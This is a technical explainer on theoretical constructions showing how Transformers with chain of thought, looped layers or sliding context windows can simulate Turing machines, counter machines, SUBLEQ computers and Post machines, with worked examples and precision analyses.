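In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) return to averages but use ordinary dot products. They point out that layer normalization rescales vectors, so a Transformer that uses it cannot hold an ever-growing number such as i in a coordinate. Their construction needs no position code because attention that spreads its weight evenly, with a value of 1 at the start marker and 0 everywhere else, yields 1/i.

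With averages, however, the same address appears as different fractions. Cell 2 is 2/3 in a vector that averages three moves and 2/4 in one that averages four. Each vector also contains the matching 1/i, and the ratio of the two numbers is the address. Merrill and Sabharwal use layer normalization to compare these ratios. They define the layer-norm hash of two numbers as

φ(x, y) = layer_norm(x, y, −x, −y).

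Here layer normalization subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides the vector by its length. The two negative copies make the mean zero, so only the division has an effect. For an address c stored as c/i and 1/i, the length is √(2c² + 2)/i, and therefore

φ(c/i, 1/i) = (c, 1, −c, −1)/√(2c² + 2).

The i has cancelled, so equal ratios give the same vector. This vector has length 1, so its dot product with itself is 1, the largest value that two vectors of length 1 can reach. For two addresses q and k, the dot product is

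φ_q · φ_k = (qk + 1)/√((q² + 1)(k² + 1)).

The dot product of the hashed addresses q and k equals 1 only if (qk + 1)² = (q² + 1)(k² + 1). Multiplying out and cancelling leaves 2qk = q² + k², or (q − k)² = 0, so the two addresses must be the same. Geometrically, the hash turns an address c into the direction from the origin to the point (c, 1), and different addresses give different directions.

Before step 5, the four log entries are for cells 0, 1, 2 and 1. Their dot products with the hash of cell 2 are 0.447, 0.949, 1 and 0.949, so attention again selects entry 3.

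To prefer later writes, Merrill and Sabharwal subtract a small penalty from each score, which decreases with the entry's position. The penalty must be too small to let a wrong address win. They show that the hashes of the neighbouring addresses i and i − 1 have a dot product of at most 1 − 1/(2i⁴), so the penalty at position i has to be less than 1/(2i⁴). The network can compute 1/i, but that is far too large. The difference 1/(i − 1) − 1/i equals 1/(i(i − 1)), which is smaller, and taking differences twice more gives

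6/(i(i − 1)(i − 2)(i − 3)).

Divided by 100, this stays below the limit for every i ≥ 5, and the construction uses a separate formula for the first few positions. A single attention layer can compute 1/i, 1/(i − 1) and the other fractions, because each is an average that leaves out a few positions at the start.

The current position holds the same address that the network is looking up, so it would match itself. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore use a mask that lets each position attend only to earlier ones. The attention head also returns the hash of the entry it found, and a feed-forward layer compares this with the hash of the current address. If they differ, no earlier step wrote to the cell, and the network reads a blank. The input is on a separate read-only tape, which the network reads with a similar hash lookup.

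The construction takes one generation step per machine step, plus one for each output symbol. It also requires a small change to the standard Transformer architecture, because the hash needs layer normalization to act on a few selected coordinates instead of the whole vector.

### From hard attention to softmax

All these lookups assume hard attention, but practical models use softmax, which gives every log entry some weight. Suppose the right entry's score is higher than every other by at least β, and the log has T entries. Each wrong entry then gets at most e^(−β) times the weight of the right one, so the weight of the right entry is at least

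1/(1 + (T − 1)e^(−β)),

and the wrong entries together get less than T e^(−β). The rounding function described earlier corrects errors of up to 1/3. A gap of β = ln(3T) is therefore enough for an exact lookup. This is 14.9 for a million entries and 21.8 for a billion.

With binary addresses the gap is already at least 1, so the designer only has to multiply the scores by ln(3T). *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* uses a slightly larger factor, about (log T)^(3/2). Its queries and keys contain only −1, 0 and 1, so their dot products are whole numbers, but standard attention divides these by √d_k, and the length d_k grows in proportion to log T. The factor is split equally between the query and key matrices, so the weights in each grow only as (log T)^(3/4).

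Averages produce much smaller gaps. In the score of Pérez and colleagues, two successive visits to the same cell around step t differ by about 4/(3t⁵). At step 1,000 the difference is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the scores would have to be about 6 × 10¹⁵ times larger for softmax to separate the visits. In the layer-norm hash, the dot product for neighbouring addresses around 1,000 is only 5 × 10⁻¹³ below 1, and the penalties that separate older from newer writes are even smaller.

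Rounding also erases gaps this small. Just below 1, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the hashes of neighbouring cells become indistinguishable around cell 60. But with binary addresses and three-valued coordinates, the 16-bit format bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ positions, according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*.

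Some error remains however large the scores are. When three entries tie, each gets a weight of 1/3, which binary floating-point numbers cannot represent exactly. The same paper therefore follows each attention layer with a feed-forward layer that rounds any value within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 to that number. An average such as c/t can take more and more values as the log grows, so a layer that rounds it would have to grow too.

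Even with binary addresses, the designer has to choose the scale for a maximum T. With a fixed gap of 15 and a log of 100 million entries, the right entry's weight can fall to 3% because the small weights on all the other entries add up. A single softmax network that works for runs of every length needs a different approach.

### Counting instead of looking up

In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved that softmax Transformers that generate a chain of thought can recognise every language that a Turing machine can recognise. Their network still keeps a log but never looks up an individual entry.

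The network simulates a counter machine instead of a Turing machine. A counter machine has a finite set of states and a few counters, each holding a whole number that the machine can raise, lower and compare with zero. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that such machines can compute everything Turing machines can. At each generation step, the network appends a token that names the transition it has just made. To find a counter's current value, it counts how often each transition occurs in the log, multiplies each count by that transition's effect on the counter, and adds the starting value. The order of the entries doesn't matter. Counting only requires attention that spreads its weight evenly, which softmax does whenever all scores are equal.

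Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that accepts strings with an even number of `a`s. A counter starts at the number of `a`s, and one transition lowers it by 2. On `aaaa`, the network makes this transition twice, computes the counter as 4 − 2 × 2 = 0, and accepts. On `aaa`, the counter goes from 3 to 1 to −1, where no transition applies, and the network rejects.

Counts don't preserve the order of the input, which doesn't matter for this example but does for most problems. Jiang and colleagues prove that their counting networks cannot recognise palindromes, for instance, without information about position. They add it with a relative position code, a term in the attention score that depends on the two positions involved. The code, which is the same for every machine, lets the network read the length of its own context as a binary number whose digits mark positions in the input.

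The network first appends dummy tokens until the sequence length encodes where the first letter of the alphabet occurs. It then keeps appending tokens to do the same for each remaining letter in turn. These lengths become the starting values of the counters.

For an input of m symbols, the lengths have more than m binary digits, so the context grows beyond 2^m tokens. An input of 30 symbols requires over a billion tokens before the simulation starts. The theorem also relies on multiplying the attention scores by log n, where n is the current length of the context. This widens the gaps between scores as the context grows, but standard softmax attention doesn't include such a factor. The result therefore shows what softmax attention can compute in principle, but a binary log with a limit on T is far more practical for compiling a machine.

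Jiang and colleagues also tested whether Transformers can learn such computations. They built counter machines for five arithmetic problems, including primality and multiplication, and trained Transformers from scratch on inputs of up to 100 symbols. With numbers in unary notation, where 5 is `aaaaa`, the models scored at least 99.7% on inputs of up to 300 symbols without a position code. With binary numbers, they scored 100% at all lengths when given the relative position code. Without it, they scored 64% to 95% at training lengths but at most 0.4% on longer inputs, which fits the prediction that order matters for binary numbers.

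### The length of the log

The log gains an entry at every step, even if the tape doesn't change. In the example, nine entries describe four cells. A machine that spends a million steps on ten cells leaves a million entries, of which at most ten are still needed. Each lookup compares the query with the whole log, so an attention head makes about T²/2 comparisons over a run of T steps.

Each lookup needs only one of the best-scoring entries, so a fast search for one such entry could replace the full comparison. In models with sparse attention, such as Big Bird, each position attends to only a few others, but these models can still simulate a Turing machine by spreading a lookup over several generation steps.

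The log can also be shorter. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, the network occasionally writes a summary containing the tape contents, the state and the head position, then discards everything before it. If no later step has written to a cell, the network reads the cell's symbol from the summary, just as it would have read it from the input before.

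A summary of s cells takes about s tokens, so writing one after every step would multiply the length of the run, but waiting too long would let the log grow large again. The network therefore writes a new summary when the log since the last one is about as long as the summary. This keeps the total number of tokens proportional to T plus the length of the input, and the context never grows much beyond the size of the tape.

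## The tape as one context position per cell, rewritten on every pass

A looped Transformer can store the tape instead of a log of writes. Position i of the context holds cell i, and each pass overwrites the vectors to describe the next configuration. The vector at position i contains the cell's symbol as a one-hot code and a bit h, which is 1 if the tape head is on that cell. Only the vector at the tape head's position also contains the machine's state. Each pass simulates one machine step without searching for a cell's latest write, because each position holds only the current symbol.

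The same weights act on every position, but a step should change only the cell the tape head leaves and the cell it enters. The cell it enters must also receive the new state, which depends on the state and symbol stored at the neighbouring position. Musat does this with a single Transformer layer, in a construction that supports a theorem about weight norm and program length.

### Setting up the tape

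In Musat's version of a Turing machine, the tape has a marker at its left end, which the machine never overwrites or moves past. A rule can also leave the tape head where it is, emit an output symbol or halt the machine. The parentheses machine almost fits this format. `B` can serve as the end marker and `E` as the blank, which is how Bates already uses it. Only the rule for reading `B` in state M has to change, because it overwrites the marker and moves left. It can write `B` back and move right into False instead.

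For an input of m symbols, the network starts with m + 2 positions. A start token becomes the end marker and carries the tape head and the starting state. The input symbols follow, and an end token becomes the first blank. For example, `B()E` has two input symbols and takes four positions.

The network appends a blank position after every pass, so the tape never runs out. After t passes, the last position is m + 1 + t. The tape head started at 0 and moved at most one cell per pass, so it is at position t or further left. The next step can move it to t + 1 at most, and that position already exists, even if the input is empty.

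### Looking up the neighbours

Musat's attention scores include a relative-position bias, a number that depends only on the offset between two positions. If the bias is 1 for the position immediately to the left and 0 for all others, every position attends to its left neighbour. This takes one weight, works for any context length and requires no addresses.

The network has three attention heads. Let j be the position that attends and i the position it looks at. The scores are:

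- left neighbour: ℓᵢℓⱼ + [i = j − 1]
- right neighbour: rᵢrⱼ + [i = j + 1]
- cell under the tape head: hᵢuⱼ

The terms in square brackets are the biases, each equal to 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The coordinate ℓ is 1 only at the first position, r is 1 only at the last, and u is 1 everywhere.

The products ℓᵢℓⱼ and rᵢrⱼ handle the two ends of the context. The first position has no left neighbour, so without ℓᵢℓⱼ all its scores would be 0 and hard attention would average over the whole tape. With ℓᵢℓⱼ, it attends to itself. The product rᵢrⱼ does the same for the last position, which has no right neighbour. In the third attention head, only the cell under the tape head scores 1, so every position attends to that cell.

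Each lookup has a single highest score, so hard attention returns an exact copy. Each attention head copies the symbol and state coordinates of the position it selects into its own buffer, a group of coordinates that was zero before the pass. Every position then has four symbol–state pairs: its own, its left neighbour's, its right neighbour's and the tape head's.

The network must omit the causal mask that text-generating models use, because the mask would block left moves, which carry the state from a later position to an earlier one.

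### Four detectors for each table entry

For every table entry (q, a), the feed-forward layer has four hidden units. They are the detector described earlier, applied to each of the four pairs:

own(q, a) = ReLU(s_q + v_a − u)

left(q, a) = ReLU(s_q^left + v_a^left − u − ℓ)

right(q, a) = ReLU(s_q^right + v_a^right − u − r)

global(q, a) = ReLU(s_q^global + v_a^global − u)

The superscripts name the buffers. The "own" detector fires at the tape head and replaces the old symbol with the new one. Another detector places the tape head for the next step by adding 1 to h and to the coordinate of the new state. Which one does this depends on the rule's move:

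| Move | Detector that places the tape head | Where it fires |
|---|---|---|
| stay | own | the current cell |
| right | left | the cell to the right |
| left | right | the cell to the left |

A right move uses the "left" detector because the cell that the tape head enters finds it in its left neighbour.

The "global" detector fires at every position and handles output and halting. Musat reads both signals at position 0, which may be far from the tape head. The tape simulation doesn't need this detector and uses only the two neighbour lookups.

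The terms −ℓ and −r prevent errors at the ends of the tape. In the first step of the example, the tape head is on cell 0 and moves right. Cell 0 has no left neighbour, so its left buffer contains a copy of its own symbol and state. Without −ℓ, the "left" detector would fire in cell 0 as well as in cell 1, and the tape would have two heads. The term −r prevents the same error at the right end, although the head never reaches the last position.

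The same layer also has units that clear h, the state, r, the buffers and the output coordinates. Because they clear r everywhere, only the newly appended blank counts as the last position.

All weights are −1, 0 or 1, and all coordinates are 0 or 1 between passes, so the required precision doesn't grow with the running time. For the parentheses machine, each vector has 51 coordinates, and the feed-forward layer has 164 hidden units, of which 120 are detectors and 44 are clearing units. Most of the detectors have no output weights that matter. Seventeen are enough: 11 to place the tape head, 3 to change symbols and 3 to halt the machine.

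### The fourth step of the example

After three passes, the machine is in state M with the tape head on cell 1, and the tape is `B(*E` followed by three appended blanks. The rule for M reading `(` writes `*`, moves right and enters state R. The four detectors for this rule give the following outputs in the first three cells:

| Detector for (M, `(`) | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| own | 0 | 1 | 0 |
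| left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| global | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In cell 2, for example, the left buffer holds M and `(`, so the "left" detector computes 1 + 1 − 1 − 0 = 1. The "right" detector fires in cell 0 but has no effect, because it has no output weights for a rule that moves right. The "global" detector has no output weights either, because this rule neither emits a symbol nor halts.

These are the changes in the old and the new cell:

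| Coordinate | Cell 1 before | Change | Cell 1 after | Cell 2 before | Change | Cell 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| symbol `(` | 1 | −1 (own) | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| symbol `*` | 0 | +1 (own) | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| tape head | 1 | −1 (clearing) | 0 | 0 | +1 (left) | 1 |
| state M | 1 | −1 (clearing) | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| state R | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | +1 (left) | 1 |

The result is configuration 4 of the trace: state R, tape `B**E` and the tape head on cell 2.

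### Keeping the state at every position

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* includes a short ALTA program that also gives each cell its own position, but keeps a copy of the state at every position instead of moving the state with the tape head. One attention head brings the symbol under the tape head to every position, so all positions look up the same table entry and update their copies identically. Two more attention heads, with offsets −1 and +1, read only the neighbours' tape-head bits, which are enough to determine which cell the tape head enters.

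In the parentheses machine, a neighbour lookup would then copy one coordinate instead of eleven, but every machine step would depend on a lookup across the whole tape. Musat needs such a lookup only for output.

### A looped network that runs SUBLEQ programs

The network in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) also rewrites the context on every pass, but it simulates a simple computer instead of a Turing machine. The computer has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". SUBLEQ(a, b, c) subtracts the number at address a from the number at address b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or negative, the program jumps to instruction c; otherwise it continues with the next instruction.

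This one instruction is enough for any computation if memory is unlimited. Giannou and colleagues prove this for their version by translating counter machines, the model that Jiang and colleagues also used. Raising a counter by 1 takes one SUBLEQ instruction, which subtracts a stored −1. Lowering a counter, or jumping if it is already zero, takes five instructions.

The context has three parts. The first positions are a scratchpad for intermediate results, the next are memory with one number each, and the rest hold the program with one instruction each. An instruction consists of three addresses in binary, with −1 in place of 0. The first scratchpad position also holds the program counter, the address of the next instruction. Each pass executes one instruction in seven stages:

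| Stage | What the network does | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | copies the instruction at the program counter into the scratchpad | 1 |
| Read | copies the numbers at addresses a and b into the scratchpad | 1 |
| Subtract | computes the difference | 3 |
| Write | copies the result to address b | 1 |
| Test | sets a flag to 1 if the result is zero or negative | 1 |
| Jump | updates the program counter | 2 |
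| Round | removes small errors | 1 |

The network therefore has ten layers, with two attention heads because the read stage looks up two numbers at once. The preprint of *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) gives nine layers, since part of the subtraction shares a layer with the previous stage. Either way, the depth doesn't depend on the program's length. *Loom* (2026) extended the design to 22 operations in eight layers.

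### Reading and writing with the same lookup

To read from memory, the scratchpad position uses the target address as both its query and its key. All other positions use their own position codes. Suppose the context has eight positions and the network is reading the number at position 5, whose address, 101 in binary, is encoded as (1, −1, 1). Position 5 and the scratchpad position both score 3 because their keys contain the same address. All other positions score at most 1.

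Attention therefore splits its weight equally between the two. If x is the scratchpad's old value and y is the value in memory, the attention head returns (x + y)/2. A feed-forward layer then recovers y:

x + 2((x + y)/2 − x) = y.

Position 5 finds the same two matches and receives the same average. To write, the network applies the formula at position 5, which gives y + 2((x + y)/2 − y) = x. A flag coordinate marks the scratchpad, and a large negative term in the hidden units switches off the update on the side that should not change. All other memory positions match only themselves, so their average equals their own value and they stay the same.

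### One instruction in numbers

Suppose address a holds 3, address b holds 5, and every number has four bits. The network subtracts 3 from 5 by adding −3 to 5. It flips the bits of 3, from 0011 to 1100, and adds 1 to get 1101, which represents −3. It then adds 0101, which is 5, and drops the extra carry to get 0010, or 2. It writes 2 to address b.

The result is positive, so the flag f is 0. Let p be the code of the next instruction in order and p′ the code of instruction c. The new program counter is

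2 ReLU(p − f) + 2 ReLU(p′ − (1 − f)) − 1

in each coordinate. With f = 0, the second term is 0 and the formula returns p. With f = 1, the first term is 0 and it returns p′.

A program ends with an instruction that subtracts 0 from a stored −1 and jumps to itself. Further passes leave the context unchanged, so the result stays in memory however long the loop continues.

### Width and precision in the SUBLEQ network

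Each vector has 8 log₂ n + 3N + 1 coordinates, where n is the length of the context and N is the number of bits per number. With 1,024 positions and 32-bit numbers, each vector has 177 coordinates. Giannou and colleagues state the width as O(log n + log N), but the matrix in their proof grows linearly with N, which matches the preprint's bound of O(log n + N).

The log n term comes from the position codes, and the preprint suggests avoiding it by using codes with more bits per coordinate. *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers* (2024) describes a constant-width network with eleven layers and three attention heads for a modified SUBLEQ.

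Giannou and colleagues use softmax, so every lookup has a small error. They prove that multiplying the scores by ln(Gdn³/e) keeps the error below e, where d is the width, n is the context length and G is the largest value in the context. For the network with 177 coordinates, values up to 1 and an error of 0.1, the factor is about 28. The last layer of each pass then rounds every value to −1, 0 or 1. The context has a fixed length, so the same factor works for the whole run.

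Addition requires more numerical precision. To compute a digit of a sum in one hidden layer, the network converts the binary digits up to that place into whole numbers and adds them. For 32-bit numbers, these sums can approach 2³³, but 32-bit floating point represents every whole number exactly only up to 2²⁴. The design therefore needs either higher precision or a slower ripple-carry adder. Giannou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse finite precision thoroughly.

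Musat avoids large numbers, but his construction relies on hard attention. With softmax, the network would need rounding, and the designer would have to choose the scaling factor for a maximum running time, as with the log.

### What a pass costs

A pass takes one layer in Musat's network and ten in the SUBLEQ network, but the two do different amounts of work. Musat's pass changes one symbol and moves the tape head by one cell. A SUBLEQ pass subtracts two N-bit numbers that can be anywhere in memory.

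Both networks update every position on each pass, even though most of the context stays the same. In Musat's network, each pass takes more computation than the last because the context grows at every step, whether or not the machine needs more tape. A machine that spends a million steps on ten cells ends up with over a million positions, as many as a log would have. Over the whole run, the feed-forward layer processes about 5 × 10¹¹ vectors. With ten fixed positions it would process only 10⁷, but the designer would have to know in advance how much tape the machine needs. The program in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* takes a limit on the tape as an input. The SUBLEQ network also has a fixed context, so it can run only programs that fit into it.

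Attention can take less computation if it doesn't compare every position with every other. Musat's neighbour lookups need only adjacent positions, and only position 0 uses the result of the global lookup. Giannou and colleagues point out that only the scratchpad has to attend to the whole context, which reduces the computation in an attention layer from O(n²d) to O(nd).

The networks also differ in how they find the cell to work on. In Musat's network, the state moves with the tape head, so the symbol it needs is always at the same position. The SUBLEQ network keeps its program counter in the scratchpad and fetches data using addresses in its instructions, which the program cannot change. A program that moves a tape head along an array therefore needs separate instructions for each cell, unless it encodes the whole tape in a few numbers, as counter machines do.

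*ALTA* removes this restriction with a SUBLEQ network that stores instructions and data in the same memory. A program can then change the addresses in its own instructions and use the same code for every cell. This version takes three layers per instruction and five attention heads.

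## The tape as a queue in a sliding context window, and whether one fixed network suffices

Both the log and Musat's looped network lengthen the context at every step, even if the machine never needs more tape. Treating the tape as a queue avoids this growth. The network appends one token per generation step and reads only a fixed distance back, so the context window slides along the text and always holds the same number of tokens. If the window is long enough for the tape, the network can keep the whole tape inside it by copying each symbol to the end before it drops out at the front.

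### Imitating a tape with a queue

A Post machine has a finite set of states and a queue of symbols instead of a tape. In each step it removes the symbol at the front, looks up that symbol and its current state in a finite table, appends a symbol at the rear and enters a new state. If it always appends the symbol it has just removed, the queue rotates.

To imitate a Turing machine, the Post machine stores the tape in order in its queue, with a mark on the symbol under the tape head. It rotates the queue until the marked symbol reaches the front, changes that symbol according to δ and moves the mark to a neighbour. Moving the mark right is easy because the right neighbour comes to the front next. But the left neighbour would already be at the rear, where the machine can't change it. The machine therefore keeps the last symbol it removed in its state and appends it only after removing the next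 one.

Here the parentheses machine goes from configuration 2 to configuration 3 on `B()E`. An apostrophe marks the cell under the tape head. At the start the machine is in state R and holds `E`, and the queue is `B ( )'`.

| Queue step | Removed | Appended | Now held | State | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `B` | `E` | `B` | R | `( )' E` |
| 2 | `(` | `B` | `(` | R | `)' E B` |
| 3 | `)'` | `('` | `*` | M | `E B ('` |
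| 4 | `E` | `*` | `E` | M | `B (' *` |

At queue step 3, the marked `)` reaches the front. The rule for reading `)` in state R is to write `*`, move left and enter M, so the machine appends the held `(` with the mark and holds `*` instead. After four steps, every symbol is back in its place, and the tape is `B(*E` with the tape head on cell 1.

On a tape of s cells, the mark returns to the front after s − 1 steps if the tape head moved left and after s + 1 steps if it moved right. One machine step therefore takes about s queue steps.

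The delay also makes the table larger. The state has to include the held symbol, whether that symbol has the mark, and whether the next one should get it. This gives 3|Q||Γ| states and 2|Γ| symbols, or 6|Q||Γ|² table entries. For the parentheses machine that is 900 entries instead of 30, although a more careful design could need fewer.

### One layer and one attention head

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) compiles a Post machine into a Transformer with one layer and one attention head. The queue always contains exactly s symbols, and the context window is s tokens long. Each token contains a symbol that the machine appended and the state it was in afterwards. The oldest token in the window therefore contains the symbol at the front of the queue, and the newest contains the current state, so these two tokens provide everything the table lookup requires.

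Li and Wang use three symbols, 0, 1 and #, where # is the blank, and write the state as c binary digits. Each vector has c + 8 coordinates:

| Coordinates | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | always 1 |
| 2 to 4 | one-hot code of the token's symbol |
| 5 to c + 4 | the token's state in binary |
| c + 5 to c + 7 | empty, reserved for the symbol at the front |
| c + 8 | position code |

The position code is 2 for the oldest token in a full window, 1 for the newest and 0 for all the others. It depends only on a token's distance from the newest one, so it moves with the window.

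All entries of the attention matrices are zero except these, which equal 1:

- query matrix: row c + 8, column 1
- key matrix: row c + 8, column c + 8
- value matrix: row c + 5, column 2; row c + 6, column 3; row c + 7, column 4; row c + 8, column c + 8

The paper swaps the usual names of the query and key matrices, applying Q to every token in the window and K to the newest one. With the usual names, the query is (0, …, 0, 1) and the key of each token is (0, …, 0, p), where p is its position code. The score is therefore p, and hard attention selects the oldest token.

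The value matrix copies that token's symbol into the reserved coordinates and its position code into the last coordinate. After the residual addition, the newest token's vector contains the current state, the symbol at the front of the queue, and 1 + 2 = 3 in the last coordinate.

When the last coordinate is 3, the feed-forward layer applies the table. A short input doesn't fill the window at first, so no token has position code 2. The newest token then attends to itself, and the last coordinate becomes 1 + 1 = 2. The network then appends a blank with the starting state and repeats this until the window contains s tokens.

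This requires no addresses or growing numbers. The attention scores are 0, 1 and 2 however long the run lasts, whereas most of the log constructions need more precision for longer runs. Softmax would bring back one dependence on size, because the gap between the top score and the rest would have to grow as ln s.

### Repairing the output

Li and Wang describe the feed-forward layer by its result. After the residual addition, the vector should have a single 1 in the coordinate for the next token, and the output matrix is the identity. But the vocabulary has 3 × 2^c tokens and the vector only c + 8 coordinates. For c = 7 these numbers are 384 and 15, and no whole number c makes them equal. As written, the dimensions don't match in either the residual addition or the output layer.

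The output matrix can repair this without a wider vector. Let the feed-forward layer write the next symbol b into coordinates 2 to 4 and the next state's digits q′₁, …, q′_c into coordinates 5 to c + 4, after clearing the old values. The output layer then gives the token with symbol a and state digits p₁, …, p_c the score

[a = b] + Σₖ (2pₖ − 1) q′ₖ − Σₖ pₖ,

where [a = b] is 1 if the symbols match and 0 otherwise. The factors 2pₖ − 1 are entries of the output matrix, and −Σₖ pₖ is the token's bias. Each digit contributes 0 if pₖ = q′ₖ and −1 if not, so the score equals [a = b] minus the number of wrong digits. The correct token scores 1 and every other token scores at most 0.

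The feed-forward layer can use the detectors from the earlier sections. If z is the last coordinate, adding z − 3 to each detector's sum switches that detector off while the window is filling, and the unit ReLU(3 − z) writes the blank and the starting state during that time. The layer has 3 × 2^c detectors, this one unit and c + 3 clearing units, so its size is fixed for a given machine.

### Window length equals memory

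Li and Wang use the construction to describe exactly what such networks can compute. Let SPACE[s(n)] be the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve with O(s(n)) tape cells on inputs of length n. Let WINDOW[s(n)] be the set of those that a Transformer of constant bit-size can solve with a window of O(s(n)) tokens and any number of generation steps. The bit-size is the number of parameters times the bits in each. The theorem is

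WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)]

for every non-decreasing s(n) of at least n.

For one direction, a Turing machine has to simulate the Transformer. It keeps the latest s(n) tokens on its tape, and each token takes a constant number of cells because the vocabulary is finite. It computes the next token in a work area of O(s(n)) cells, appends it, deletes the oldest token and clears the work area. The tape therefore never holds more than one window and one work area, even if the Transformer generates exponentially many tokens.

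For the other direction, the queue construction turns a Turing machine into a Post machine with a queue of about s(n) symbols, then turns that Post machine into a Transformer with a window of the same length.

If s(n) is a polynomial, the theorem gives PSPACE, the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve with polynomial memory. The puzzle game Sokoban is among the hardest of these. Most researchers expect the hardest problems in PSPACE to take more than polynomial time, so a log of the run would become very long for large inputs, but the window only has to hold one configuration.

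The queue takes more generation steps than a full log. A run of T machine steps on s tape cells takes on the order of T × s tokens. A million steps on ten cells takes about ten million tokens, each computed from a window of about ten. The attention head makes around 10⁸ comparisons in total, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ with a full log. For a million steps on a million cells, however, the network would have to generate about 10¹² tokens, while a log needs only about a million.

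### Several queues of different lengths

Most of that overhead comes from rotating the whole tape to change one cell. Later the same year, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduced the overhead per machine step from s to s^c for any c > 0, where c is now an exponent rather than the number of state digits. The window remains proportional to s.

The proof first splits the tape at the head into two stacks. One contains the cells to the left and the other the cells to the right, each with the nearest cell on top. To move the head right, the machine pushes a symbol onto the left stack and pops one from the right stack. It only needs the tops of the stacks, so deeper symbols can be stored in queues that take longer to rotate.

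Each stack consists of k levels of queues. Let r be s^(1/k), rounded up. Level i stores up to 2rⁱ symbols in two half queues and has a buffer queue of the same total length. The top of the stack is in level 1. To push a symbol, the machine rotates level 1 until the first free place comes round, which takes about r steps. When a level is full, half of its symbols move to the next level. Pops work in reverse, and an empty level refills from the next. To recognise the last symbol before the free places, Li and Wang use the same one-symbol delay as in the table above.

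A transfer between levels i − 1 and i takes on the order of rⁱ generation steps. But it leaves all lower levels half full, so at least rⁱ⁻¹ pushes or pops must follow before the next transfer at that level. On average, each level therefore adds about rⁱ/rⁱ⁻¹ = r generation steps per push or pop. With a fixed number of levels, a machine step takes on the order of r = s^(1/k) generation steps.

Every token now contains one symbol from each queue as well as the state. Each queue has its own attention head, which always looks back by that queue's length minus one. If the text is too short to look back that far, the head selects the newest token instead. The network detects this with a bit in each token that marks whether its position is odd or even. All queue lengths are even, so the intended token is an odd number of places back and has the opposite bit. If the bits agree, the network reads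 a blank, or an input symbol for the input queue.

A one-tape machine needs 6k attention heads, because the tape is stored as two stacks and each stack has k levels of three queues. The heads can all be in one layer or spread over several. For a tape of a million cells, 18 heads give r = 100 and 36 give r = 10, so a machine step takes on the order of 100 or 10 generation steps, respectively, instead of a million.

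Li and Wang point out that large language models already have thousands of attention heads. With 6,000 heads and a two-tape machine, r would be 2 for any tape of up to 2⁵⁰⁰ cells, and the heads would attend over distances that double from one level to the next. They take this as theoretical support for such sparse attention patterns, in which a model can produce a token without attending to the whole context.

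The comparison leaves out the size of the vocabulary. If a token contains one of three symbols for each of 18 queues, there are 3¹⁸, or about 387 million, possible tokens for every state. With 6,000 queues, there are 3⁶⁰⁰⁰. "Constant bit-size" requires only that these sizes not depend on s, and they don't. But they are too large for anyone to build the construction with many queues, so it serves only as a proof about growth rates.

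### The objection that a family of networks is not one machine

In both constructions the window grows with the tape. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that such a proof does not show that a Transformer is Turing-complete. The usual definition requires one fixed object to compute a given function on inputs of every length. Most proofs instead provide a different Transformer for each length, with a longer window, higher precision or both. Cui and colleagues call this a scaling family.

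They compare it with Boolean circuits. In 1972 John Savage showed that any problem a Turing machine can solve in time t(n) has a circuit of size O(t(n)²) for each input length n. No single circuit is universal, however, because a circuit has a fixed number of inputs.

In the log constructions, every token can attend to the entire history, so the window has to grow with the length of the run. Looped networks need a position for every memory cell. Cui and colleagues list *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* as an exception on precision because its precision stays constant, but they still classify it as a scaling family because its window has length s(n).

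Their alternative is a fixed system made up of a Transformer, a rule for choosing the next token, and a context manager. The Transformer has fixed weights, fixed precision and a window of N tokens. The context manager is the software that decides which tokens to put into the window when the text is longer than N. An unrestricted context manager would make the question trivial, since it could run a Python program and ignore the Transformer. Cui and colleagues therefore allow only simple operations on a stored string, such as removing tokens from the front and appending tokens at the end.

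### What a fixed window can compute

Some coding assistants summarise the earlier part of a conversation when the window fills. In the version that Cui and colleagues analyse, the Transformer replaces the tokens in the window with a summary, and the context manager then adds more of the unread input. The system never rereads input it has already summarised. It retains only what is in the window, and a window of N tokens from a finite vocabulary has finitely many possible contents.

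Such a system uses constant memory and can recognise only regular languages, the ones a finite automaton can recognise. It can't check palindromes or binary addition at every length. It also can't check balanced parentheses, because the number of open ones can exceed any fixed count. We can infer little from this limit about inputs of ordinary size, though, because a window of 100,000 tokens, with 50,000 possible values for each, has about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible contents.

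The summarised log from the earlier section doesn't contradict this result. Its summaries contain the whole tape, so its window grows with s.

The outcome is different if the context manager treats the text as a queue. At each step, it gives the Transformer the first N tokens as input, appends the predicted token to the end of the whole text and removes the first token. The text can be far longer than the window, but it stays as long as the input because each step adds one token and removes one. Cui and colleagues prove that this system has exactly the power of a Turing machine whose tape length is proportional to the input length, even with N = 2.

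Part of the proof is a one-layer Transformer that computes any function of two tokens a and b, with ordinary softmax and no position code. Let u and v be the one-hot codes of a and b. If the tokens differ, one attention head gives a score of 1 to a and 0 to b, and the other does the reverse. With e ≈ 2.718, they return

o₁ = (e u + v)/(e + 1) and o₂ = (u + e v)/(e + 1).

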